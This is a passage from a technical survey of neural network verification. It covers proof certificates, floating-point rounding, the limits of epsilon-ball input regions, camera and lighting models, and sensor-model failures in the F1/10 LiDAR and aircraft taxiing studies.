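*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added such certificates to Marabou. The checker goes through the cases and computes the linear combinations, which is much simpler than the original search. If numerical instability made the solver wrongly report "proved", the check fails and the user gets a warning. The proofs can be long, and there may be no method that always gives short ones. Such a method would show that NP = coNP, which would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

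The proofs tend to be extremely large, which uses up memory and slows the checker. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes steps that the final argument does not need. Its best method reduced proof size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%.

The proof checker can also have errors. Marabou's first checker was written in C++, and its floating-point precision was open to question. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a replacement with unlimited precision, written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. Because more reliable checking is usually slower, the new checker offers several modes. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) adds formal guarantees for the checker, including a proof of the Farkas lemma.

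Certificates remain rare, and Ladner and colleagues list them as a longer-term goal for the competition. They may become more valuable as people start to write verifiers with AI coding tools. Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, was developed over two months with Claude Code. It received no penalties, but a certificate would let users check its proofs without trusting its code. Even a perfect certificate covers only f, not what happens when the car's computer adds in a different order.

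### The size of the error in an ordinary network

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Toby Murray measured how rounding affects networks that nobody had tampered with. He used three 32-bit image classifiers and a formally verified certifier that proves local robustness within a given radius but assumes exact arithmetic.

Murray first asked whether rounding could make any of these guarantees false. He moved from a test image across the boundary between two labels, then searched back along the line for a pair of very close inputs that the running network labelled differently despite a certificate. He collected 30 such pairs for each network, with radii from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The standard radii for these networks, 0.141 to 0.3, are at least 70,000 times larger. With 16-bit arithmetic, the radii of the pairs reached 9 × 10⁻³, about a sixteenth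 of the smallest standard radius.

He then searched around every certified test image at the standard radius and found no counterexample. The search was not exhaustive, so counterexamples may still exist. He explains that most images passed the check by margins much larger than the rounding errors. The certifier also overestimates how sensitive the network is, which gives extra protection. An exact verifier does not, so rounding is more likely to matter when it proves a property with almost no margin, as with the braking network at 25 m.

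In 32-bit arithmetic, the braking network's few multiplications and additions produce a total rounding error of less than 0.000001 in the command. The network's margin on the original region is 0.05, at least 50,000 times larger. A sensor that reads 3 m too long can change the command by 0.09. For an untampered network with a margin like this, rounding error is negligible compared with a sensor error of that size. Verifier bugs are harder to dismiss because they can produce a false proof whatever the margin, and nobody has measured how often this happens outside benchmarks.

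The judgement about rounding does not apply to a network from an untrusted source. Murray shows that an adversary who controls the weights can obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii.

A verifier can also account for the running network's rounding. Murray's method keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a bound on how much the floating-point outputs can differ from the exact ones, over all inputs within the radius. The check takes milliseconds per input. The method reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on the CIFAR-10 classifier, where measuring the network's rounding in advance recovered most of the loss. The bound has to be tight to be useful. ERAN's GPUPoly, an older tool, lost most of its certificates at 32-bit precision on most of the same networks because it allowed too much for its own rounding.

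Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as another option because it can keep the rounding error within a known bound. A fixed-point number is a whole number of equal small steps. Adding two of them is exact unless the total is too large to store, so the order of addition doesn't matter, and only operations such as multiplication need rounding. With steps of 2⁻¹⁶, each rounded product is off by at most 2⁻¹⁷, and a sum of 300 of them by at most about 0.0023. A verifier can allow for this error at every neuron, but the engineer has to choose a number range wide enough to prevent overflow.

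All these methods depend on a description of the computer. Murray's theory assumes the standard floating-point rules and needs different constants for systems that replace extremely small results with zero. The network file is also an incomplete description of the computation. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that the ONNX documentation defines convolution, a basic operation in image networks, only by saying that it "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

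The competition's organisers also had to choose an environment. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints slightly, so two tools could give contradictory answers and both be right. In 2026 they required inputs to satisfy the constraints exactly and computed the outputs with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program for running networks. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that the verdicts still depend on the implementation.

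Part of what looks like solver error is therefore modelling error. If a verifier correctly bounds f and the car runs r, the solver has made no mistake, but its result describes a different computation from the one the car performs. A library update can also change r without changing any weights. Assumptions about the arithmetic are unusually easy to enforce, however, because an engineer can fix the number format, the software version and the order of addition before the car leaves the factory, unlike the weather or the traffic.

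## Input regions that do not match the inputs that matter

The input region of the braking property is easy to criticise because its numbers are physical quantities. An engineer can ask whether the sensor will ever report an obstacle at 22 m and, if so, widen the region. Input regions for images are harder to criticise because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Ideally, the region would contain exactly the images that can occur, a set researchers call the data manifold. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* explains, this set usually has no precise mathematical definition, so most specifications replace it with small regions around known images.

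### What an ε-ball assumes

For local robustness, the region contains every image within a distance ε of a known image x₀:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

An ε-ball is the set of inputs within distance ε of a given input, measured with an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The ℓ∞ norm is still standard, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses it. Pixel values here run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

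Let f(x) be the label the network gives to an image x, and O(x) the label people would give it. A robustness proof shows that f(x) = O(x₀) for every x in the ball of radius ε around a labelled image x₀. The engineer wants f(x) = O(x), which follows only if O(x) = O(x₀) throughout the ball, meaning no change of size up to ε alters what the picture shows. The verifier cannot check this, because the property file gives the true label only for x₀.

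### A certified network that gives wrong answers

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* using MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They used an existing network with a certified accuracy of 87% for ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4, which means that for 87% of the test images, the network was proven to return the original's correct digit for every image in the ball. This radius is large because it lets a black pixel rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white one fall from 1 to 0.6.

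The researchers looked inside these balls for images that people would read as a different digit. Their automatic method slightly rotates, shifts and resizes training images of other digits to find one that resembles a given test image. It then changes the value of each pixel in the test image by at most 0.4 to bring it closer to that target. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the same limit. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with untouched digits. For each untouched digit, more than 90% of the people gave the same label.

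If a digit counts as changed when at least 70% of people agree on a new label, the alterations changed the digit in 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the hand-made ones. The network still gave the original digit for 96% of the automatic examples, so it agreed with people on only 60% of them (the paper's detailed results give 63%). It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made examples, compared with the 10% expected from random guessing among ten digits.

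Other networks also disagreed with people on the automatically generated examples that had changed people's answers. An ordinary network with no defence agreed with people on 51% of these examples, while Binary-ABS, a network designed to resist small changes, agreed on only 8%. When the researchers trained a series of networks to withstand increasingly large changes, agreement with people fell.

Tramèr and colleagues attribute a network's ability to ignore such changes and still read ordinary digits well to the dataset. MNIST contains only centred, straightened, nearly black-and-white digits and lacks the ambiguous images between them, so crude features can predict the label and also survive large changes. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, though presumably not in handwriting generally. Test accuracy does not reveal the problem because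 the test images have the same gaps as the training images. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved agreement with people, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reported that no method yet improved robustness to label-changing examples while preserving the usual kind of robustness.

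A more precise verifier would not have helped, because the network's answer is constant across the certified balls. An exact solver would confirm every one of those certificates and might add others that looser bounds had missed. If a better network correctly answered "5" once the changes had turned a 3 into a 5, the exact solver would report that image as a counterexample, because the property requires the answer "3".

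An altered image can stop matching its original label at radii much smaller than 0.4, which weakens the objection that 0.4 is extreme, though not the objection that nobody's handwriting looks like these examples. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) used a radius of 8/255, or about 0.03, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. An attack made the study's best network misclassify 2,629 test images. A small test with human volunteers suggested that 727 of these, more than a quarter, no longer showed a clear object or showed one of the wrong class, so the original label was no longer a fair standard for them.

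The second point depends on the application, because in some settings a small change to the input alters the true label. Liu (2023), in *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, describes a network that watches a person working beside a robot and predicts what they intend to do, such as reaching or assembling. A slight change in the movement can change which intention it reflects. When researchers trained the network on altered movements but kept the original labels, its validation accuracy was 58.5%, compared with 81.6% for ordinary training of the same length. A method in which people checked the labels of the altered movements reached 92.0%.

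### Why no radius is right

The obvious response is to shrink the ball. Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest label-changing perturbation as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : x + Δ shows a different class from x }

A ball around x with a radius below ε*(x) contains no image of another class, but it may leave out many images of x's own class. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, and people call everything from −10 to 3 a cat and everything above 3 a dog. For the known cat at 0, ε*(x) is 3. A ball of radius 2.9 covers the cats from −2.9 to 2.9, so the network can misclassify every cat between −10 and −2.9 without violating the property. A ball of radius 5 covers more cats, but a proof for it guarantees that the network misclassifies the dogs between 3 and 5 as cats.

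Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a goldfinch photograph. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise of the same ℓ2 size, which leaves the picture looking unchanged. Any ℓ2 ball around the original contains both versions or neither, so it either includes an image that should get a different label or excludes one that should keep the same label.

A better measure of distance could help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an ideal one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. They call a distance *aligned* if, for every input x, all inputs of the same class are closer to x than any input of another class. With an aligned distance, we could keep one labelled image of each class (ten for MNIST) and give each new image the label of the closest one. Alignment guarantees that the closest image belongs to the right class, so this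 method would never make a mistake and we would not need the network. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

This result concerns a distance that works for every pair of inputs. For a small ball around x₀, the distance only has to work near x₀, so a cautious engineer can still choose a radius small enough that the ball contains no mislabelled images. The remaining problem is that such balls contain few real images.

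### Regions that miss the next real image

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the ℓ∞ distance between every pair of MNIST images with the same label. For each digit, even the smallest distance was well above 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 verification competition. A ball of that size around one image therefore contains no other image of the same digit from the dataset. Geng and colleagues reported that such balls around the training images cover 0% of the test images.

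The ℓ∞ norm is part of the reason. If a pen stroke shifts by two pixels, some pixels go from black to white, a change of nearly 1, although the digit looks the same. Larger balls do not solve the problem, because they soon include images that the network misclassifies. Geng and colleagues describe a test image of a 1 and the training image closest to it. An altered image that the network classifies as an 8 is only 0.2 from that training image, closer than the test image is. Any ball around the training image that reaches the test image therefore contains a counterexample, and an exact solver would correctly report that the property is false.

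In the risk inequality, event A requires the input to fall inside the region. If almost every new image falls outside, P(not A) is close to 1 and the proofs give no useful bound on the risk, even if the network does well on those images. An engineer could run the verifier on each new image as it arrives, but the image's true label would be unknown, so the proof would show only that the network gives the same answer for similar images, and that answer could be wrong. In the example from Liu's slides, the tools prove robustness around sampled pictures of pandas, but the problem requires robustness on all pictures of pandas.

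Geng and colleagues' solution is to define the region according to which neurons in the network are on or off. Other researchers still define the region in terms of the input but change its shape.

### Limits set by neighbouring data

*Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary* (Kim, Parviainen and Malde, 2020) limits each known data point's region to inputs within ε that are at least as close to it as to any other known data point. In the paper's example, a point of class A lies at (1, 1) and a point of class B at (2, 1). With ε = 1, each point falls inside the other's ball, so no classifier can label both points correctly and be robust around both. Reducing the radius to 0.5 for every point removes the conflict but makes the regions around isolated points needlessly small.

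Their alternative is to cut each ball off where another data point becomes closer:

R(x) = Vor(x) ∩ B(x, ε)

B(x, ε) is the ball of radius ε around x, and Vor(x) is the *Voronoi cell* of x, the set of inputs closer to x than to any other data point. These cells never overlap, so ε can grow until the regions cover almost the whole input space.

The assumption is now that every input has the same label as the closest known input. Kim and colleagues prove that, as ε grows without limit, the most robust classifier on the training data is the nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns labels in exactly this way. No other classifier is as robust, apart from ties on the cell boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues' proof uses the same kind of classifier, but with an aligned distance. With an ordinary distance, the classifier mislabels any input whose closest known input has a different true label, and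 so would a network that satisfied the property everywhere. Kim and colleagues do not analyse performance on new data.

Voronoi cells may not exclude the label-changing digits. Where the original has a black pixel and the target has a white one, the automatic method changes the pixel to 0.4, which is 0.4 from the original and 0.6 from the target. The altered image can therefore still be in the original's cell under the ℓ∞ norm. Voronoi cells are also hard to specify, because each cell depends on the other data points. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that training sets range from thousands to hundreds of millions of items, too many to write directly into a specification.

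### Camera motion

An engineer can define the input region by the physical change that alters the image, such as a camera rotation, rather than by how much the pixels change. When a camera turns by one degree, a large share of the pixels may change considerably, but all the changes depend on one number, the angle. An ε-ball around the original image that is large enough to contain the turned image also contains a vast number of images that no camera movement could produce. A limit on the angle is also easier to justify than a value of ε, because someone can measure how far a camera shifts in its mount.

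The 2026 verification competition included a benchmark of this kind, MetaRoom, in which a network classifies objects in indoor scenes. Its creators used a dense cloud of 3D points to calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes as the camera moves. Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees as example ranges of movement, far smaller than the movements that knocks and vibration are likely to cause in a working robot. The limits are also set separately for each pixel, even though all the pixels depend on the same camera movement, so the region still contains images that no camera movement could produce.

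Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, keep that connection. For a given range of movement, they calculate how each pixel's brightness varies with the camera's position or angle. They sample this curve and fit straight-line segments above and below it. The curve might cross those segments between samples, so they use a Lipschitz constant to bound how far it could cross them, and move the segments outwards by that amount. An exact verifier then checks the network for every image that fits between the segments.

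They applied the method to networks from earlier competitions, using 100 test images from each dataset. These are the shares of images that they could certify for rotations of up to 5°:

| Camera movement | Digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting sideways) | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (up or down) | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (left or right) | 25% | 7% | 0% |

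Some of the traffic-sign runs timed out. For the digits, the certified share under yaw was 76% at 1° and zero at 10°. Durand and colleagues also tested a runway-visibility classifier for pilots, which its developers had trained without a robustness objective. They certified 16% of the images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. The remaining images are not all failures, because the verifier is exact only for the set that the segments enclose, and that set includes some images the camera could not produce.

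These proofs assume a flat scene, such as a road sign or a runway, with nothing blocking the view as the camera moves. They also assume an ideal pinhole camera whose lens distortion is known. Smaller choices also affect the result, such as how to fill the part of the view that was outside the original photograph before the camera turned. For CIFAR-10 and a yaw of up to 2.5°, Durand and colleagues certified 34% of images when they filled this gap with black, and 42% when they repeated the pixels at the edge. The region still surrounds one known photograph, so a picture of a different runway lies outside it.

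*Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) considers a robot guided by a fixed camera that may be misaligned by up to 1° and 1 mm in each direction. It samples these misalignments at random instead of covering all of them. The calibration and test samples come from the same uniform distribution, so a probabilistic guarantee based on them depends on real misalignments following that distribution too.

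### Lighting

In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) examined an Airbus prototype that recognises aircraft, vehicles and people from a taxiing aircraft. They modelled brightness changes by adding the same number b to every pixel, and contrast changes by multiplying each pixel's difference from a fixed average by a number c. An extra layer at the front of the network performs this calculation, so an ordinary verifier can handle it. For a 32 × 32 image, the region then has one free number instead of 1,024.

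The classifier was much more vulnerable to noise, meaning arbitrary changes within an ε-ball, than to changes in brightness or contrast. Elboher and colleagues find this somewhat reassuring, since outdoor light is hard to predict. However, part of the result follows from the definitions. A ball of radius |b| includes the change that adds b to every pixel, so no network can be less robust to brightness than to noise of the same size.

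The proof assumes that light affects the whole image in the same way. A low sun brightens one side of a vehicle and leaves the other in shadow, which no single value of b or c can reproduce. Elboher and colleagues describe the number of possible operating conditions, including weather, time of day and scenery, as effectively infinite.

### Learned models of the images

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training networks against input changes that come from a model of natural variation, such as different weather or lighting, instead of changes within a norm limit. Fog and snow have no simple formula, but a second network can serve as this model by learning from examples what foggy or snowy images look like.

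Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a learned model for verification. They start with front-camera images from a driving simulator, each paired with a control action, and train a variational autoencoder on them. This is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder D that turns z back into an image. They group the compressed images by action and enclose each group in a region C with flat sides. For left turns, the property is:

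for all z in C, f(D(z)) is a command to steer left

The verifier, α,β-CROWN, treats the decoder and the controller as a single network. The search is easier because z is much shorter than an image. The region also represents left turns in general, not just images close to one photograph. Parameshwaran and Wang retrain the autoencoder on images with altered brightness, rotations, shifts and motion blur to include disturbances.

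The proof covers only the images that the decoder produces from C. Autoencoders tend to lose fine detail, and a distant pedestrian may occupy only a few pixels. If the decoder never draws that pedestrian, the proof does not cover the scene. Counterexamples are also harder to interpret, because the controller may have failed on an image that no camera would record. The same simulator images train both the controller and the autoencoder, so a situation missing from the simulator is missing from both the controller's training data and the input region that the proof covers.

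An exact solver can determine whether the property holds for every z in C, but it cannot check whether the decoder's images match what a camera sees on the road. An engineer can measure part of that gap by encoding new camera images and counting how many fall inside the regions, much as Geng and colleagues did with test images and ε-balls. For each image that falls inside, the controller should also give the same command for the original as for the decoder's reconstruction.

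## Sensor models and what they leave out

Most of the input regions in the previous section start from images. An engineer can also list the states of the world that can occur, calculate what the sensor would report in each one, and give the verifier the resulting set of readings. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, point out that a car camera's possible images are difficult to describe as constraints on the input. States are much easier to describe. For example, one line is enough to specify that the car is within 2 m of the centreline and has turned by at most 60°.

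### From states to network inputs

In the braking example, the sensor model h gave one reading for each state. Noise means that one state can produce many readings, so let h(s) now be the set of all inputs that the network could receive in state s. If S is the set of states the engineer wants to cover, the input region is

X = {x : x ∈ h(s) for some s in S}

The state also determines the right answer λ(s), such as the true distance to an obstacle. For an allowed error Δ, the property is:

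for all s in S and all x in h(s), |f(x) − λ(s)| ≤ Δ

A sensor model gives every input a right answer, whereas people have labelled only the image at the centre of an ε-ball. The verifier therefore checks that the network's answer is correct, not just that it stays the same. If two states with different right answers can produce the same image, the network's answer must be within Δ of both.

*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* proves such properties with an algorithm called Tiler:

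1. Divide S into small tiles, such as all camera positions between 10.0 and 10.1 units from the centreline.
2. For each tile, find the lowest and highest right answers, l and u.
3. Use the sensor model to calculate a box that contains every input the sensor could produce from that tile.
4. Run a verifier to bound the network's output on the box, which gives l′ and u′.
5. Calculate the error bound for the tile, max(u′ − l, u − l′).

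If the network's output for the tile above lies between 9.6 and 10.9, its error there is at most max(10.9 − 10.0, 10.1 − 9.6) = 0.9 units. The largest such bound over all the tiles holds for all of S.

The researchers tested Tiler on a computer-generated road, where one unit represents about 5 cm. A network estimates the camera's sideways offset (up to 40 units, or 2 m, either way) and its angle (up to 60° either way) from a 32 × 32 pixel image. The sensor model traces a ray from each pixel through the camera's focal point and gives the pixel the brightness of whatever the ray hits. As the camera moves within a tile, the point the ray hits moves over a small patch of road, and the pixel's range runs from the darkest to the lightest spot in that patch.

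With 960,000 tiles and an exact mixed-integer solver, the computation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units (63 cm) and the angle error never exceeds 7.13°. In 99% of the state space, the offset error is below 2.65 units (13 cm). Sampling found actual errors of 9.12 units and 4.08°, so the proven limits are at most 3.54 units and 3.05° too high. Part of this gap exists because each box, like the regions in the MetaRoom benchmark, gives every pixel its own range, and smaller tiles give tighter limits.

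The modelled road has painted lines of fixed brightness, a black sky and nothing else, and the camera is always 1 m above the ground. The network was also trained on 130,000 images generated by this same model. The result therefore does not cover shadows, worn paint or other cars. According to *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, the method should work well when the state has few dimensions and the observation process "can be precisely modelled".

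### Flagging inputs without a guarantee

After the proof, the system can check whether a new image lies in any of the boxes and, if not, flag that the guarantee does not apply. It uses the boxes instead of the exact region X because the researchers knew of no practical way to decide whether an image belongs to X. For an image that the model covers, the right answer is within the proven error of the network's answer, so the system can speed up the search by checking only the tiles in that range.

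This check can miss a sensor fault that produces a plausible image. If the camera's mount twists by 5°, the camera records the same image it would if the car had turned by 5°. The image lies in a box, so the system raises no flag, but its estimate of the car's heading is off by 5°.

A second test in the same work used LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The network identifies the shape of a sign from 1,024 beams, each with a maximum reading of 300 units. The sensor model adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 units. This noise is unbounded, so the researchers widened each beam's range by five standard deviations, or 1.5 units, on each side. The resulting box contains all 1,024 readings with probability above 0.999 if real errors follow the assumed distribution. If a beam that should read 40 returns no echo and reads 300 instead, the error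 is more than 860 standard deviations. Under this model, such an error is practically impossible, but LiDAR beams do fail to return an echo near reflective surfaces.

### A racing car in a hallway

*Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (2018) verified a LiDAR-steered robot by dividing the workspace into regions where each reading is a linear function of the robot's position plus a constant. The LiDAR always faced the same way. In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues verified controllers for a car that turns, then drove the car to see whether the proofs held.

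The F1/10 is a racing car at one-tenth scale. In the study, a neural network steered it through a right-angled turn in a hallway, at a constant throttle and a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. If a wall is at perpendicular distance d and a ray makes an angle φ with the perpendicular, the sensor model gives the reading

r = d / cos φ

For a wall 0.75 m away, a ray at 60° from the perpendicular reads 1.50 m, and turning the car by 1° changes this by about 5 cm. A ray at 80° is nearly parallel to the wall and reads 4.32 m, which the same turn changes by 47 cm. A small uncertainty in the car's heading can therefore become a large uncertainty in the network's input. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow both possibilities.

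A full scan has 1,081 rays, but 12 of the 16 set-ups used only 21. The property to be verified was that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during a 7-second run through the turn. The verifier, Verisig, split the starting range into slices of 0.5 cm or less and checked each separately. With 41 rays, it finished 98 of 100 slices for the smaller of two networks, but with 61 rays it verified nothing.

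Verifying the network took only about 10% of the total verification time. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the physical side of the problem, especially the LiDAR model, is much harder to verify.

The researchers trained twelve controllers with 21 LiDAR rays, using the reinforcement-learning methods DDPG and TD3. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out commands and receives rewards for good results. The training used the same car and LiDAR models as the proofs. Verisig verified seven of the controllers, ran out of time on four, and crashed while checking one, so the lack of a proof does not mean that a controller was unsafe.

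Each controller then drove the real car ten times with most reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is a weaker requirement than staying 0.3 m away. These totals come from adding up the results for individual controllers:

| Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, verified (2) | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
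| DDPG, not verified (4) | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| TD3, verified (5) | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3, not verified (1) | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| All twelve | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

When the surfaces were covered, the seven verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the five unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). These counts do not show that the proofs made a difference, although Ivanov and colleagues say that the verification result was strongly correlated with safe performance in these runs. The covered runs do support another of their claims, that the LiDAR model is fairly accurate when no rays go missing. Controllers trained on that model were safe in about 90% of the runs, and the researchers blame the remaining crashes on LiDAR faults that the covers did not eliminate.

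With the surfaces uncovered, the verified controllers were safe in 47 of 70 runs (67%) and the others in 29 of 50 (58%). The training method explains this difference better than the proofs do. TD3 controllers were safe in 54 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60, and five of the seven verified controllers were trained with TD3. The two verified DDPG controllers did worse than the other DDPG controllers, with 0 and 2 safe runs out of 10 each. Ten runs per controller is a small sample, but it shows that a verified controller can crash almost every time.

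The difficulty of finding a proof was somewhat more informative. Verisig needed 0.2 cm slices for the two verified DDPG controllers, but 0.5 cm was enough for all five verified TD3 controllers. Ivanov and colleagues take the need for thin slices as a sign that a controller may be sensitive to small changes in its input. Slice thickness is only a rough guide, because two controllers that Verisig could not verify even with 0.1 cm slices were safe in 8 of 10 uncovered runs.

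### Wrong parameters and missing events

The uncovered surfaces reflected some rays away from the sensor, so the LiDAR reported no obstacle in that direction. The sensor model does not include such events, which is a different kind of error from a wrong parameter, such as a constant offset in the readings.

Widening the input region accounts for a wrong parameter, as it did for the braking network. If each reading may be up to 5 cm too long or too short, the engineer extends the interval for every ray by 5 cm at both ends and verifies the property over the larger set.

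Widening does not work for a lost ray. A wall 1.5 m away produces a reading of 5 m, the maximum range in the study, so the ray's interval has to run from 1.5 to 5 m. Any ray might be lost, so every ray needs an interval that extends to 5 m. The box then includes the scan in which all 21 rays read 5 m. A car that receives this scan at every step holds the same steering angle, so it cannot drive along a straight hallway and then take a turn. The property is therefore false over the wider set, and an exact solver would correctly find it false.

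The sensor model has to describe the event itself, for example by allowing at most five of the 21 rays to disappear at once. This rules out the empty scan, but it leaves 27,896 possible patterns of lost rays at each of the 70 time steps in a run. Ivanov and colleagues instead simulated four of the controllers with random patterns of five missing rays near the turn, and the shares of safe runs were 24%, 51%, 75% and 83%. In the uncovered hallway, the same controllers had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of 10. The researchers could therefore identify the unreliable controllers in simulation, but they could not train one that withstood the missing rays.

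They discovered this event when the car crashed. A solver cannot reveal it, because the solver has only the sensor model. Some researchers bound the perception error directly instead of modelling the sensor. This bound is called a *perception contract*.

### Learning which rays disappear

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, used recordings from the hallway to add lost rays to the sensor model. The original geometry calculates an ideal scan for the car's position. A neural network then predicts which rays will be lost, and the model resets those to the maximum range. They chose this design because the output of an ordinary generative network changes continuously. It could not jump from 1.5 m to 5 m without also producing unrealistic readings in between, which would make verification harder.

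The training data came from 115 recorded runs. The recordings did not include the car's position, so the researchers estimated it from the scans using the existing car and LiDAR models. They labelled a ray as lost if its reading differed from the ideal one by more than a threshold. Any error in the estimated position could therefore produce wrong labels.

They also trained a *denoiser*, a network meant to restore the ideal scan before it reaches the controller. Verisig proved that one TD3 controller, combined with the denoiser, takes the first turn safely from anywhere in a 20 cm starting range under the modelled ray losses. The proof required 8,236 slices, averaging about three hours each. Networks accounted for 42% of that time, probably because the noise model and the denoiser are networks too, so a faster network solver would help more here than in the 2019 study.

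The evidence that the noise model matches the hallway is weaker than the proof. Waite and colleagues used all 115 runs for training, leaving no separate test set. The noise model in the proof correctly predicted the complete pattern of lost rays for 87% of scans. It predicts only one pattern for each position, so the proof does not cover the car when a different pattern occurs.

The steering commands from real and modelled scans differed little on average, but the difference sometimes reached 30°, the full range from hard left to hard right.

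Finally, Waite and colleagues compared how often each controller was safe in simulation and in the hallway, without the denoiser. For the controller in the proof, the rates were close, at 92% and 90%. Another controller was safe in 88% of simulated runs but only 4 of 10 real ones. If its true rate were 88%, the probability of four or fewer safe runs in ten would be about 0.04%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. For that controller, the model greatly overestimates safety in the hallway. Waite and colleagues describe the numbers of crashes as very close, but their main comparison includes only four controllers, and this one appears in the appendix. They also state there that all twelve controllers had been verified in 2019, although the earlier study lists proofs for seven.

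Waite and colleagues did not test the repaired system on a real car and left that to future work. All their recordings came from one environment, so using the model in another building would require new data and a statistical test there.

Noise that changes smoothly is easier to model. The same study looked at Mountain Car, a simulated benchmark in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. One network estimates the car's position from an image, and other networks imitate changes in contrast and blur. Across 2,000 test runs, position estimates from modelled images differed from those based on the simulator's images by at most 0.09, or 5% of the possible range. Verisig proved that the car reaches its goal for every contrast and blur setting in the chosen ranges. However, the blur was made by overlaying shifted copies of simulator images, so this test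 compares one model with another, not with a real camera.

### Cameras on a runway

A geometric camera model seems well suited to aircraft landing, because a runway is flat and its dimensions are known. In a pinhole camera, an object of width W at distance Z produces an image of width

w = F × W / Z

where F is the focal length in pixels. With F = 1,000, a runway 45 m wide is 15 pixels across from 3,000 m away and 15.5 pixels from about 2,900 m. Misjudging the width by half a pixel therefore changes the estimated distance by about 100 m. If F is wrong by 1%, the estimate is off by about 30 m at that range, and the engineer can allow for this by widening h(s). Snow covering the edge of the runway is a missing event, and no range of focal lengths includes it.

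The runway proofs by Durand and colleagues use this geometry, but each covers only small camera movements around one photograph, which is much weaker than a guarantee about a whole landing.

Geometry alone does not capture details such as skid marks and changing light. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes replacing the camera with a generative model as one current approach.

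Katz, Corso and colleagues did this in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) for an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images and a second network tries to distinguish them from the training images. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is visible. Feeding its images to the controller creates a single network with four inputs instead of the original image's 128 pixels. Unlike Parameshwaran and Wang's decoder, this generator takes the state as an input, so a verifier can follow the aircraft from one moment to the next.

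Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and calculated the range of steering commands for each, to within a tolerance of 0.0001. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions. The result was inconclusive for states in which the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has too little time to turn. They also proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10° reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there.

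These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and the researchers narrowed that set after seeing their initial verification results. They found that the generator often produced visibly flawed images when the two extra numbers were near their limits of −1 and 1, so they restricted both numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8. Removing unrealistic images is reasonable, but the restriction also changes the statement being proved and could exclude realistic images.

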